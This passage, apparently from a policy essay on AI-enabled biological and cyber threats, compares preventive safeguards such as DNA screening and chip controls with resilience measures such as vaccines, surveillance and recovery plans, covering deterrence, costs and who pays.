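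A state can make surveillance and treatment less effective by choosing a weapon that its target is poorly prepared for. A toxin, for example, may not cause a growing outbreak that could be detected early. But a contagious pathogen could spread to the attacking state's own population, so even hostile governments have a reason to want good surveillance.

### Prevention or resilience?

DNA screening, user vetting and chip controls are preventive, and each guards a particular route to harm. Repaired software and a well-prepared health service provide resilience. They limit the damage whichever route the attacker took, which is a large advantage against novel misuse. A vaccine programme, for example, works the same way whether a pathogen came from an AI design, a stolen sample or a bat.

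Resilience can also discourage an attack without anyone identifying the attacker, because a target that recovers quickly offers less to gain. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), uses this idea as its framework. The state-backed hackers in the earlier example fail nine times in ten and lose only 1 when defenders stop them. Halving the value of success from 100 to 50 would lower their expected gain from 10 to 5. That is less than their expected cost of 5.9, so the attempts would stop.

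Prevention still has an advantage over resilience because it can work before anyone gets hurt. The earliest victims of an outbreak fall ill before anyone has a vaccine. Recovery plans can restore a hospital's computers after an attack, but they can't make stolen military plans secret again. A government that relied only on resilience would also leave lone users free to keep trying to cause harm, even though a simple check on a DNA order might stop them.

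Resilience is also expensive. In 2021 the White House proposed a pandemic preparedness plan that would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. That is far more than DNA screening costs, but only about 0.4% of the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated Covid-19 would cost the United States. The money would also help against natural pandemics, so much of it would be well spent even if nobody used AI to make a weapon. Gronvall similarly argues for putting more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness, while still calling DNA screening necessary.

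Companies have little reason to pay for most of these safeguards themselves. An AI developer that funded sewage monitoring would protect its competitors' customers as much as its own, and a software company gains nothing when someone installs a patch for another company's product. Governments can raise the money through taxes or require companies to contribute, but the poorest countries cannot raise enough either way, and an outbreak that begins in one of them may spread for weeks before richer countries detect it.
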